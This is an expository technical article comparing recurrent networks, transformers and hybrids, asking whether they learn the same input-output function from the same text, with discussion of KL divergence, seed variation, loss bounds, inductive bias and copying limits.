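# Do different neural network architectures learn similar functions from the same data? Recurrent networks, transformers and the training objective

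## The question, the architectures and the measures of similarity

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This mapping from text to probabilities is the model's input-output function. Training shapes the function by adjusting the network's weights, the many numbers inside it, until the probabilities fit a large body of text. The network's architecture, the design of how its parts connect, stays fixed during training. Engineers have built language models on several quite different architectures, and it is not obvious what difference the choice makes. Models with different architectures might learn different functions from the same text, or they might learn nearly the same function and differ only in how much data and computing they need to learn it.

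Some practitioners hold a strong form of the latter view. James Betker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, wrote after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI that nearly every model with enough weights and training time on the same dataset "converges to the same point". Betker concluded that the dataset determines behaviour and the architecture does not. The post's examples were large image generators built on convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), which produced the same images as ones built on transformers. The post contains no measurements, and applying its conclusion to text requires a further inference.

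Betker later turned the claim into a specific prediction about language models. It involves two pairs of models, all trained to the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The first pair is a transformer and a Mamba model (a modern recurrent network), both trained on the Pile, a public collection of English documents. The second pair is two transformers, one trained on the Pile and the other on Reddit comments. Betker expected the average responses to be nearly identical within the first pair and quite different within the second. One critic called this circular because it compares models only after making them equally good. That seems too harsh, since two models can have the same exam score and still write very differently, as Betker expected of the two transformers.

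The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a similar argument about inductive bias, an architecture's preference among functions that fit the training data equally well. Branwen argues that the biases of current architectures become negligible at a scale that is small in absolute terms and achievable with budgets of millions to billions of dollars, provided that signals can pass through the network without exploding or vanishing. In Branwen's view, transformers are basically recurrent networks that are easier to optimize.

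The obvious objection is that transformers displaced LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of the 2010s, for a reason. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that transformers first eclipsed recurrent networks in machine translation and then became the backbone of language modelling. Branwen accepts this history, and has pointed out that LSTMs in practice make little use of anything more than a few hundred tokens back. But the objection and the claim can both be true, because an architecture may be much slower or more expensive to train and still be approaching the same function. It is less clear how much the claim's provisos exclude. Betker limits it to networks with "the same basic components", and if attention counts as a basic component, the claim does not cover the comparison between LSTMs and transformers and becomes much less interesting.

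The answer matters because most of what researchers know about the behaviour and safety of language models comes from transformers, and other designs are now in serious use. Merrill and colleagues list hybrids, which mix attention with recurrence, with up to 9 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. These hybrids include Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5. If a hybrid makes the same predictions as a transformer, then a finding about the transformer's behaviour, such as a tendency to flatter users, should carry over. A safety tool that reads a model's internal vectors should carry over only if the internals match too.

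### Next-token prediction and loss

When a network trains on the sentence "Anna lent Ben her bike, and Ben thanked Anna," it receives the words up to "thanked" and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. If it gives "Anna" a probability of 0.6, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.6$, or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss would be only 0.11 nats for a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 nats for a probability of 0.01. Training then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

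The network makes such a prediction at every position in the text, and the loss of the model as a whole is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the actual token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. The formula has no term for the architecture or anything else inside the network. On average, $L$ is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the tokens that follow a given text.

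### How four architectures process the sentence

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries along a state of fixed size:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The prediction after step $t$ depends on $h_t$ alone. The lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* describe the classical version, in which $F$ applies the same weight matrices and nonlinear function at every step. If the comma counts as a token, "Anna" is the first token of the example and "thanked" is the ninth, so any information about Anna that the network uses after reading "thanked" must persist through eight further updates.

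**The LSTM** (long short-term memory, 1997) makes that survival easier. It keeps a memory vector $c$ and updates it by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

where $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1, which set how much of the old memory stays and how much new content goes in. If some entries of $f_t$ stay close to 1, the information that Anna was the lender can pass through "her bike, and" almost unchanged. The drawback is speed. The gates depend on the LSTM's own output at the previous step, so a computer cannot start on "thanked" until it has finished with "Ben". *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removed this dependence, and training on sequences of 512 tokens became 175 times faster.

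**A linear RNN** makes the update linear in the state, which also allows training in parallel. The state is typically a matrix $S$ that works rather like a lookup table. From each token the network computes a key $k_t$ (roughly, the label to file something under), a value $v_t$ (the thing to file) and a query $q_t$ (the label to look up). *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) sorts models of this kind by their update rule, and the simplest rule just adds each new entry to the table:

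$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The output $o_t$ goes on to the next layer. Because the state is only a running sum, a computer can work out all the partial sums of a long text at once. In the example, the first few words might file "Anna" under a key that means something like "lender", and the query at "thanked" would pull it out again. (Keys in real networks are long vectors and seldom have such tidy meanings.)

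Simple addition causes trouble when facts change. Had the text gone on to say that Ben then lent Anna a helmet, the table would contain both names under "lender", added together. The delta rule fixes this. As *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) describes it, each step erases the value stored under the current key and writes a blend of the old value and the new one:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$$

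The term $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is what the table currently returns for that key, and $\beta_t$ sets how much to correct it. Gated DeltaNet, the linear RNN in several of the large hybrids, also multiplies the whole old state by a factor between 0 and 1 at each step, so that old entries fade. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares its newer version with Mamba-3 and Kimi Delta Attention, among others, and gives each a main state of 262,144 numbers per layer, a size that stays the same however many tokens the model has read.

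**A transformer** keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens separate. At "thanked", an attention layer compares the current query with every stored key and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

with $d$ the length of the key vectors. If most of the weight falls on the first token, the value computed from "Anna" arrives more or less intact, however long ago the name occurred. The simple linear RNN is a close relative. Writing out its running sum gives $o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$, which is attention without the exponential and the normalization. Those two operations let a transformer concentrate sharply on one token, and they are also why it cannot fold the past into a single matrix. The price is memory. Merrill and colleagues calculate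 that a standard attention layer needs 512 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens, against roughly 1 MiB for the Gated DeltaNet layer in their hybrid.

**A hybrid** stacks recurrent and attention layers. Olmo Hybrid, the 7-billion-parameter model that Merrill and colleagues trained, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, and one attention layer. On the example sentence, the recurrent layers can track who has lent what to whom, while the attention layers can access the word "Anna" directly. Li and Merrill (2026) explain in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* that, in theory, attention should suit copying and matching brackets, and recurrence should suit tracking a changing state.

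### What "the same" can mean

People who say that architectures converge make different claims, and each claim needs its own measurement. In a comment on *Were RNNs all we needed?*, François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, said that "all architectures will converge to the same performance in the large-data regime". His claim is about scores, while Betker's is about what models output. The Platonic representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that models, even models of text and models of images, converge on the same internal representations.

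For *equal average loss*, the measure is the difference between two models' losses on the same text. Li and Merrill subtract the hybrid's loss from the transformer's on each token, then average the differences. An average gap of 0.04 nats means that the hybrid gives the actual next token about 4.1% more probability (as a geometric mean), since $e^{0.04} \approx 1.041$. Two models with equal average loss can still make very different individual predictions, for example if one has losses of 0.2 and 1.0 on two tokens and the other has 1.0 and 0.2.

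Two models make *equal predictions* if they give the same probabilities after the same text, meaning that they have the same input-output function. One common measure is the correlation between the log-probabilities that two models assign to the words that actually occurred. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports correlations of at least 0.93 between small transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (another modern recurrent design). The correlation had already reached that level by step 80 of 4,000, when the models had probably learned little beyond how common each word is. High correlations are easy to reach in language, because any competent model predicts "the" well and rare nouns poorly, so they don't show that two models are nearly identical.

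Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, give a sharper reason for caution. Imagine two models that both ignore context and predict from word frequency, one with much more confidence than the other. Their correlation would be close to 1, although their probabilities differ. Two untrained models show the reverse: both spread probability almost evenly over all tokens, so they nearly agree, yet the correlation between them is close to 0. Fehlauer and colleagues therefore use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities:

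$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{s} p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $s$ and is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to each. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "thanked". One model gives 0.6 to "Anna", 0.3 to "her" and 0.1 to "everyone", and the other swaps the last two figures. Both have the same loss on "Anna", and a correlation would not show a difference at this position either, but the KL divergence is 0.22 nats. In practice, the measure is limited to models that divide text into the same tokens.

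*Equal internal computation* is the hardest to test. Researchers usually run two networks on the same inputs, record the vectors that a layer of each produces, and compare the two sets. They can't compare the vectors unit by unit, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys measures that deal with this problem. Some first rotate one set of vectors to best fit the other. Others check whether the same pairs of inputs have similar vectors in both networks, which also works for layers of different widths. The result depends on how much a measure ignores. For example, one that ignores every invertible linear transformation can rate very different representations as equivalent when a layer has more units than there are test inputs.

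Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models can behave alike while working differently inside. If their behavior differs, their internals must differ too, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. They add that models may agree on a test set only because its inputs are easy, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences.

### Two seeds as the yardstick

None of these measures has a natural threshold for calling two models "the same". A divergence of 0.1 between a transformer and an LSTM can't be interpreted without knowing how much two transformers would diverge. We can measure this because training is partly random. A random number, the seed, determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models.

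van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how large this effect is. They took Pythia, a family of openly released transformers, and compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally stable across seeds. The individual answers were not. Agreement came to about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four options, if the models spread their answers evenly, a kappa of 0.5 means that two seeds choose the same option about 62% of the time. So models of one architecture, with the same training text and almost the same score, disagree on more than a third of such questions.

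Further training does not always bring seeds together either. Fehlauer and colleagues measured the KL divergence between Pythia seeds during training and found that the models grew sharply apart between steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context, even as their loss kept falling. The larger models then slowly drew closer again, while the smallest mostly did not. At the end, the seeds agreed much better on frequent words and function words ("the", "of") than on rare words and content words. The difference between larger and smaller models gives some support, within a single architecture, to Betker's proviso about having enough weights. If chance differences shrink as models grow, an architectural difference of constant size also becomes easier to see.

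In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of changing the random seed with the effects of other changes on a common scale. They estimated the divergence between models, in bits per byte, from the log-probabilities that each model gave to the same 10,000 texts.

| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
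|---|---|
| Two seeds of Pythia 410M | about 0.1 |
| Two sizes of Pythia | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs from all model types | 2.2 (median) |

The last row does not isolate the effect of architecture, because models of different types, such as Llama and Mistral, usually differ in training data and recipe as well, and many share the transformer design. Isolating it requires an experiment that holds everything else fixed and includes several seeds of each design. Michaelov and colleagues did this with six seeds, using each one to train a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order. Architecture matters to the extent that models of different designs differ more than seeds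 of one design do. This control takes a lot of compute at large scale. The comparison between Olmo Hybrid and its transformer counterpart, Olmo 3, rests on one released 7-billion-parameter model of each kind, so judging the gap between them requires an estimate of seed variation from much smaller models.

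## What next-token prediction determines and what it leaves open

The best theoretical argument that different architectures learn similar functions starts from the loss, which depends only on a model's predictions. If a single set of predictions minimizes the loss, every network that trains well enough should make those predictions. This argument is valid, but it applies only to networks whose loss is near the minimum, and only to the kinds of text that the training data contain.

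### One function minimizes the loss

Suppose that a true distribution generates the text. It gives each context $c$ (the text so far) a probability $P(c)$ of occurring, and each possible next token $s$ a probability $p(s \mid c)$. The model's own probability for that token is $q(s \mid c)$. Over unlimited data, the average loss is

$$L(q) = -\sum_c P(c) \sum_s p(s \mid c)\,\ln q(s \mid c)$$

Since $-\ln q = -\ln p + \ln(p/q)$, the loss splits into two parts:

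$$L(q) = \underbrace{-\sum_c P(c) \sum_s p(s \mid c)\,\ln p(s \mid c)}_{H} \;+\; \sum_c P(c)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

The first part, $H$, is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text remains even to someone who knows the true distribution. It does not depend on the model. The second part is the KL divergence from the true distribution $p$ to the model $q$, averaged over contexts. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $q$ equals $p$ in every context that occurs. The lowest possible loss is therefore $H$, and an LSTM and a transformer that both reach it must compute the same function on those contexts.

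In the earlier example, suppose the first model's probabilities after "thanked" (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) are the true ones. The entropy at this position is then 0.90 nats, which is also that model's expected loss. The model that swaps the last two figures has an expected loss of 1.12 nats, and the excess of 0.22 nats is the KL divergence.

On simple artificial data, networks do reach the minimum loss. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) trained Mamba on random Markov chains, sequences where the next symbol depends only on the last few. The model had to estimate each new chain's probabilities from the sequence itself. The best estimator for this task is a smoothed count, which in its simplest form adds one to each symbol's count. With two symbols, if "a" has followed "b" three times out of four, the estimate is $(3+1)/(4+2)$, or 0.67, rather than 0.75. A single Mamba layer learned to predict this way.

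Even when the training objective has a unique minimum, training doesn't lead every architecture to it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compared networks on tasks with a known best prediction and looked for traces of that prediction inside them. Transformers and Mamba learned similar representations by different mechanisms, but the LSTM's final layer contained almost no linear trace of how uncertain the correct prediction should be ($R^2 = 0.004$).

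### How close two good models must be

Real models stop short of the minimum, so it matters how much they can disagree when they are merely close to it. A convenient measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(q_1, q_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |q_1(s) - q_2(s)|$$

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same set of tokens, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In the example above, swapping 0.3 and 0.1 gives a distance of 0.2.

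Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, connects this distance to the KL divergence: $\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)/2}$. Let $e = L(q) - H$ be a model's excess loss, which by the decomposition is its average KL divergence from the truth. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so the model's average distance from the truth is at most $\sqrt{e/2}$. Two models can't be further from each other than the sum of their distances from the truth. Hence

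$$\text{average } \mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2) \;\le\; \sqrt{e_1/2} + \sqrt{e_2/2}$$

If both models are within 0.02 nats of the minimum, each square root is at most 0.1, so their predictions differ by at most 0.2 in total variation on average. If both are 0.5 nats above it, the bound is 1, which is useless because total variation can never exceed 1.

This supports the central part of Betker's claim: as two models' losses approach the entropy, their predictions must approach each other, whatever is inside the models. But the bound shrinks slowly because of the square root, so halving it requires cutting both excess losses to a quarter. Calculating the bound also requires $e_1$ and $e_2$ individually, and nobody knows the entropy of natural text exactly. Researchers can measure the difference between two models' losses very precisely, but this gives only $e_1 - e_2$.

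The bound also gives only the maximum disagreement between two models. Two models that are both 0.5 nats above the minimum loss might still agree almost perfectly if they make the same mistakes, so their actual disagreement has to be measured.

### Equal loss with different predictions

Two models with losses above the minimum can have the same average loss yet assign different probabilities to the actual next token at every position. Suppose model A gives the actual next token a probability of 0.9 on half the tokens of a text and 0.4 on the other half, and model B does the reverse. The loss is 0.105 nats at 0.9 and 0.916 nats at 0.4, so both models average 0.51 nats, but their losses differ by $\ln(0.9/0.4)$, or 0.81 nats, on every token. A matched transformer and hybrid, compared token by token in a later section, show a milder version of this pattern.

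Averaging the probabilities of A and B would give 0.65 on every token, for a loss of 0.43 nats, which is lower than either model's own loss. Because the logarithm curves downwards, mixing two models of equal loss always lowers the loss if they assign different probabilities to tokens that occur. So if two models with equal loss differ in this way, neither has the minimum loss.

Equal loss can conceal a difference in accuracy as well. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied a simple case in which a model chooses between two answers, always with the same confidence. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss.) With accuracy $a$ and confidence $1-\gamma$, the loss is

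$$-a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a loss of 0.61 nats. A model that is right 81% of the time and always 95% confident has the same loss, because each of its errors adds much more to the total. If its accuracy were 80%, its loss would be higher than the first model's, even though it would still be right more often.

Averaging the loss over a long text can also make an error almost undetectable. Veličković and colleagues proved this for transformers that copy strings of bits, with most of the common ways of encoding position. If such a model copies every initial segment of some endless string with complete confidence, then there are other, ever longer strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them falls towards zero. For example, a 1 at the end of a run of 0s affects the model's output less as the run gets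 longer, and eventually the model writes a 0 in its place. Only one of the $N$ positions is wrong, so the error's share of the average loss shrinks as $N$ grows. The gradient on the failed string vanishes too, which leaves training with no signal to correct the error. They observed the same trend, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google.

### Rare and impossible contexts

Because the decomposition weights each context by $P(c)$, errors in rare contexts add little to the average loss. Suppose a model is perfect except in 1% of contexts, where its KL divergence from the truth is 2 nats. Its excess loss is only 0.02 nats, which counted as very good in the calculation before last. Yet if each of those contexts has only one correct token, the model gives that token a probability of about 0.14. In contexts that make up a millionth of the text, an error of 10 nats would raise the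 average loss by 0.00001 nats.

Such contexts can involve abilities that people care about. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They started from an artificial distribution for which earlier work had proved that a perfect predictor learns in context. They showed that, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero and long enough prompts, another distribution lies within $\varepsilon$ of it in KL divergence but gives the wrong answer. A long series of examples in exactly this format is very improbable as text, so changing what follows it barely affects the KL divergence. Low loss alone therefore can't explain why language models learn in context.

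When a context $c$ never occurs, $P(c)$ is zero and the loss does not constrain the model's predictions there. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which break the ordering rule. Such a prompt can still be completed so that the string has equal numbers of both letters, and the transformer did this in 43.7% of cases. They also trained two other versions, one with a helpful extra training signal and one with a misleading one. All three reached the same minimal test loss but completed the rule-breaking prompts very differently.

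That experiment varied the training of one architecture, while Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) compared different architectures in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*. One of their artificial languages consists of strings that start with b and contain an even number of a's. After training, they gave the models prompts that started with a and checked whether the completed strings had an even number of a's. Guessing would succeed half the time. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds.

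| Architecture | Test loss | Even number of a's, normal prompts | Even number of a's, impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.276 ± 0.007 | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.14 |
| Mamba | 0.274 ± 0.006 | 0.63 ± 0.13 | 0.59 ± 0.06 |
| Transformer | 0.277 ± 0.005 | 0.39 ± 0.40 | 0.45 ± 0.46 |

The losses are practically the same, but the LSTM follows the rule far more often than Mamba. The transformer's result is harder to interpret because a standard deviation of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 means that some seeds nearly always followed the rule and others hardly ever did. Five seeds are therefore too few to distinguish it from Mamba. The models also differ on normal prompts. The rule mainly affects where a string may end, which is probably too small a part of the loss to show up in the average.

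No architecture was best on every language. The transformer was best on languages with nested or paired brackets and those with equal numbers of several letters, while the LSTM and Mamba did better on simpler languages that require tracking whether a count is odd or even.

### When the true function is out of reach

The argument from the minimum also assumes that a network can represent the true distribution. If it can't, the best possible outcome of training is the closest function that it can represent:

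$$q^*_A = \arg\min_{q \in F_A} \sum_c P(c)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $F_A$ is the set of functions that architecture $A$ can compute at a given size. Two architectures have different sets, so the functions that best predict the next token can differ between them even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. For instance, a recurrent network with a fixed-size state must lose some details of a long text that a transformer can look up. The best function for each architecture errs in contexts that are rare or that need the most capacity to predict accurately, and the contexts that need the most capacity differ between the two architectures.

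This is less of a problem for larger networks, which fits Betker's condition that a network have enough weights. But a network may fail to learn a function it can represent. Transformers can in principle compute parity (whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones), yet they reliably fail to learn it on long strings.

### Random weights as a prior over functions

Where the data leave several functions open, the choice among them depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. One way to isolate the effect of the architecture is to skip training altogether. A researcher fills a network with random weights, records which function it computes, and repeats this many times. The frequencies make up a prior $P(f)$, the probability of each function before the network has seen any data. Bayes' rule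 then gives the probability of each function after a training set $S$:

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

If the labels contain no noise, $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 for a function that fits every example and 0 for any other, so the functions that fit keep their relative probabilities. If one of them is a thousand times as common as another among random networks, it remains a thousand times as likely after training.

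Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, found that ordinary optimizers in wide networks approximate a kind of Bayesian inference that draws random weights until some of them fit the data, although nobody trains networks that way. The approximation breaks down when a network's internal features change substantially during training, as they often do in useful networks.

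For networks whose inputs are strings of bits, Mingard found that the prior on a function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity, $P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)}$, where $K(f)$ estimates the length of the shortest description of the function. A simple function is therefore much more likely than a complex one, which partly compensates for how many more complex functions there are. With small random starting weights, $a$ is about 1. If the weights have a larger variance, $a$ drops below 1, complex functions are together more likely than simple ones because there are so many of them, and the trained network generalizes badly.

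### Sensitivity in transformers and LSTMs

Description length is difficult to compute, so comparisons between architectures mostly use a simpler measure. The sensitivity of a function $f$ at an input $x$ is the number of bits whose flip changes the output. Averaging this over all inputs and dividing by the length $n$ gives

$$\mathcal{S}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i})\big]$$

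where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. In other words, $\mathcal{S}$ is the chance that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the answer. For parity it is 1, since every flip turns even into odd. For a function that just reports the first of 20 bits it is 0.05, and for a function with random outputs it is about 0.5. Many practical tasks have low sensitivity. Replacing one word of a film review, for example, seldom turns it from positive to negative.

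Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) made the first detailed comparison in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. They began with untrained networks whose weights were drawn at random from a wide range. The transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs had much higher sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was still lower, but by less.

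Random LSTMs are much more likely than random transformers to compute parity. There are over four billion possible functions on strings of five bits, so one picked at random would almost never be parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled 10 million small LSTMs and found that about 1 in 30,000 computed it. None of 10 million random transformers did.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, until the networks made no errors. Because the labels were random, the data did not favour any particular labelling of the strings outside the training set. Both architectures learned low-sensitivity functions first and more sensitive ones later. The transformers consistently finished with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs, so the two architectures had learned different functions from the same examples.

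On data with a real pattern, the same contrast between architectures can determine whether a network generalizes. One task was to compute the parity of 4 particular bits out of 40, from 30,000 examples. Transformers solved it, while LSTMs got every training example right but stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings. When the task was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalized easily and transformers struggled to fit even the training data.

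Bhattamishra and colleagues reported two results that did not fit their hypothesis. The architectures performed similarly on versions of these tasks with strings of varying length, and transformers trained to classify the sentiment of real reviews did not have lower sensitivity than LSTMs. The second result matters more for language models because it suggests that real text may constrain the learned function enough to hide the difference between architectures. Bhattamishra and colleagues also cautioned that low sensitivity doesn't directly explain transformers' success on sparse parity.

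### Why transformers are insensitive on long inputs

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) later explained the effect for transformers. It proved that on long inputs a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change in the weights ruins the fit. Training is unlikely to settle at such a point.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, strengthened this into a statement about random weights. When the attention scores stay within fixed limits, flipping one bit in a string of length $N$ changes attention's weighted average by only about $1/N$. The network can amplify this small change enough only through layer normalization, which divides each vector by its own spread. Dividing by a spread near zero greatly magnifies small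 differences, but this happens in such a small region of the space of possible weights that random weights almost surely miss it. For long enough inputs, a random transformer therefore has at least some strings on which no single flip changes the output. Since every flip changes parity, random weights almost never produce it.

By comparison, a function chosen uniformly at random has a string of this kind only about 63% of the time, so the effect reflects a bias of the architecture and not just how common insensitive functions are. Kövér and colleagues also found that the bias persisted after training. Their theorem concerns very long inputs, though, so it doesn't show which functions transformers can't learn in practice. For example, it rules out the function that reports the first bit, which transformers learn easily at moderate lengths.

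A low-sensitivity bias is sometimes a handicap. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and LSTMs on strings with randomly flipped input bits, then tested them on clean strings. When the target was the majority of a few particular bits, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, even at modest noise levels. Transformers were also better at learning sparse parity from noisy inputs. But they failed on most random functions of a few bits. The best prediction from a noisy string is roughly a vote among the clean strings that could have produced it, and this vote is usually a simpler function than the target. The transformers learned something close to the simpler function, so they were nearly optimal on noisy data but wrong on clean data. LSTMs also failed on these random functions, so neither architecture's bias suited the task.

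### What counts as simple

Whether transformers have a "simplicity bias" depends on how simplicity is measured. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data, when programs are written in RASP, a small language designed to mirror a transformer's operations. *ALTA* (2024) used a different language and found that trained transformers behaved more like a 31-rule program than a 7-rule program that could solve the same task. The longer program needed fewer layers, so it was simpler for a transformer, though not for a person reading the rules. Sensitivity, another measure, is tested by disturbing one input at a time, and *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues for disturbing all the inputs at once instead.

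*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that the simplicity bias depends heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies to each unit. Changing it can alter what a network learns even if the overall design stays the same, so the bias is not a fixed property of transformers or LSTMs.

The scale of the starting weights can matter just as much. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) trained Mamba on artificial data that two rules fit equally well. The first rule applies two learned operations in sequence, and the second gives the same answer if the operations are swapped. Mamba nearly always learned the first rule when the starting weights were small, but learned neither when they were large. Earlier work had found that the starting scale determines which of the two rules a transformer learns, so comparing the architectures at a single scale could be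 misleading. The optimizer also affects what a network learns, and later experiments measure this effect in the internal features of trained networks.

### When recurrent and feedforward networks learn the same thing

Most of this evidence comes from experiments on particular tasks. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, instead derived conditions under which two architectures must agree. They compared a recurrent network with a deep feedforward network, which passes its input through a series of layers. Drawing each time step of the recurrent network as a layer makes the two look alike:

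$$h^t = W^{(t-1)}\,\phi(h^{t-1}) + U x^{t-1}$$

The only difference is that the recurrent network uses the same matrix $W$ at every step, while the feedforward network has a separate matrix for each layer.

Their theory describes very wide networks after training by gradient descent with added noise. This procedure samples from a Bayesian posterior over the weights, so random weights define the exact prior, not just an analogous one. The theory tracks how similar the hidden vectors are at each pair of time steps. Correlations between different steps can build up in the recurrent network because it shares weights across steps, whereas the feedforward network's independent matrices remove them.

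The first case has an input only at the start and a target only at the end, as in classifying an image. The outcome depends on the strength of the learning signal relative to the scale of the weights:

$$\lambda = \frac{y^2}{v\,w^{T-2}\,u}$$

Here $y$ is the size of the target, $T$ is the number of steps, and $u$, $w$ and $v$ set the variances of the input, hidden and output weights. Below a critical value of $\lambda$, the two networks have the same internal representations and make identical predictions. Above it, the hidden vectors at different steps begin to align in the recurrent network but not in the feedforward network. The last step still separates the classes in the same way in both networks, and their predictions stay qualitatively similar. Internal representations can therefore diverge well before the input-output function changes much.

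Tasks with targets at many steps produce a larger difference. Bauer and colleagues trained both networks to output a sine wave but gave them the correct value at only some time steps. The recurrent network filled in the rest of the wave from a few points. The feedforward network matched the given points and predicted values near zero elsewhere. It can compute everything the recurrent network can, so it could have represented the whole wave, but its prior did not favor functions that connect one step with the next.

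The mathematics mainly covers linear networks on very small tasks, although the threshold also appears in nonlinear networks. The result doesn't carry over directly to the comparison between recurrent networks and transformers, because a transformer also applies the same weights at every position in the text. The dependence on the starting weights may carry over, however. Shrinking $u$, $w$ and $v$ raises $\lambda$, which in the theory corresponds to starting training from smaller weights. The same two architectures, trained on the same data, can therefore fall on either side of the threshold depending on the size of their starting weights.

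## Copying, recall and state tracking in theory and in small models

Theorists have found tasks on which recurrent networks and transformers differ in what they can represent. Copying a long text takes more memory than a recurrent network's fixed-size state can provide, and following a long series of changes seems to take more layers than a transformer of fixed depth has. But trained networks usually fail long before these limits. Experiments on small models suggest that the architectures differ more in what they learn easily than in what they can represent.

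### The counting bound on copying

Suppose a recurrent network reads $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of size $D$, followed by a marker that tells it to repeat them. What it writes after the marker depends only on its state at that point. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ values, so the network can write at most $2^b$ different strings (if it always picks its most probable token), while there are $D^L$ strings that it might have to copy. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this into a bound:

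$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, but there are 17,576 strings of three letters, so a network with such a state can copy at most 5.8% of them. The bound applies to both LSTMs and linear RNNs, no matter how many weights they have or how much they compute at each step.

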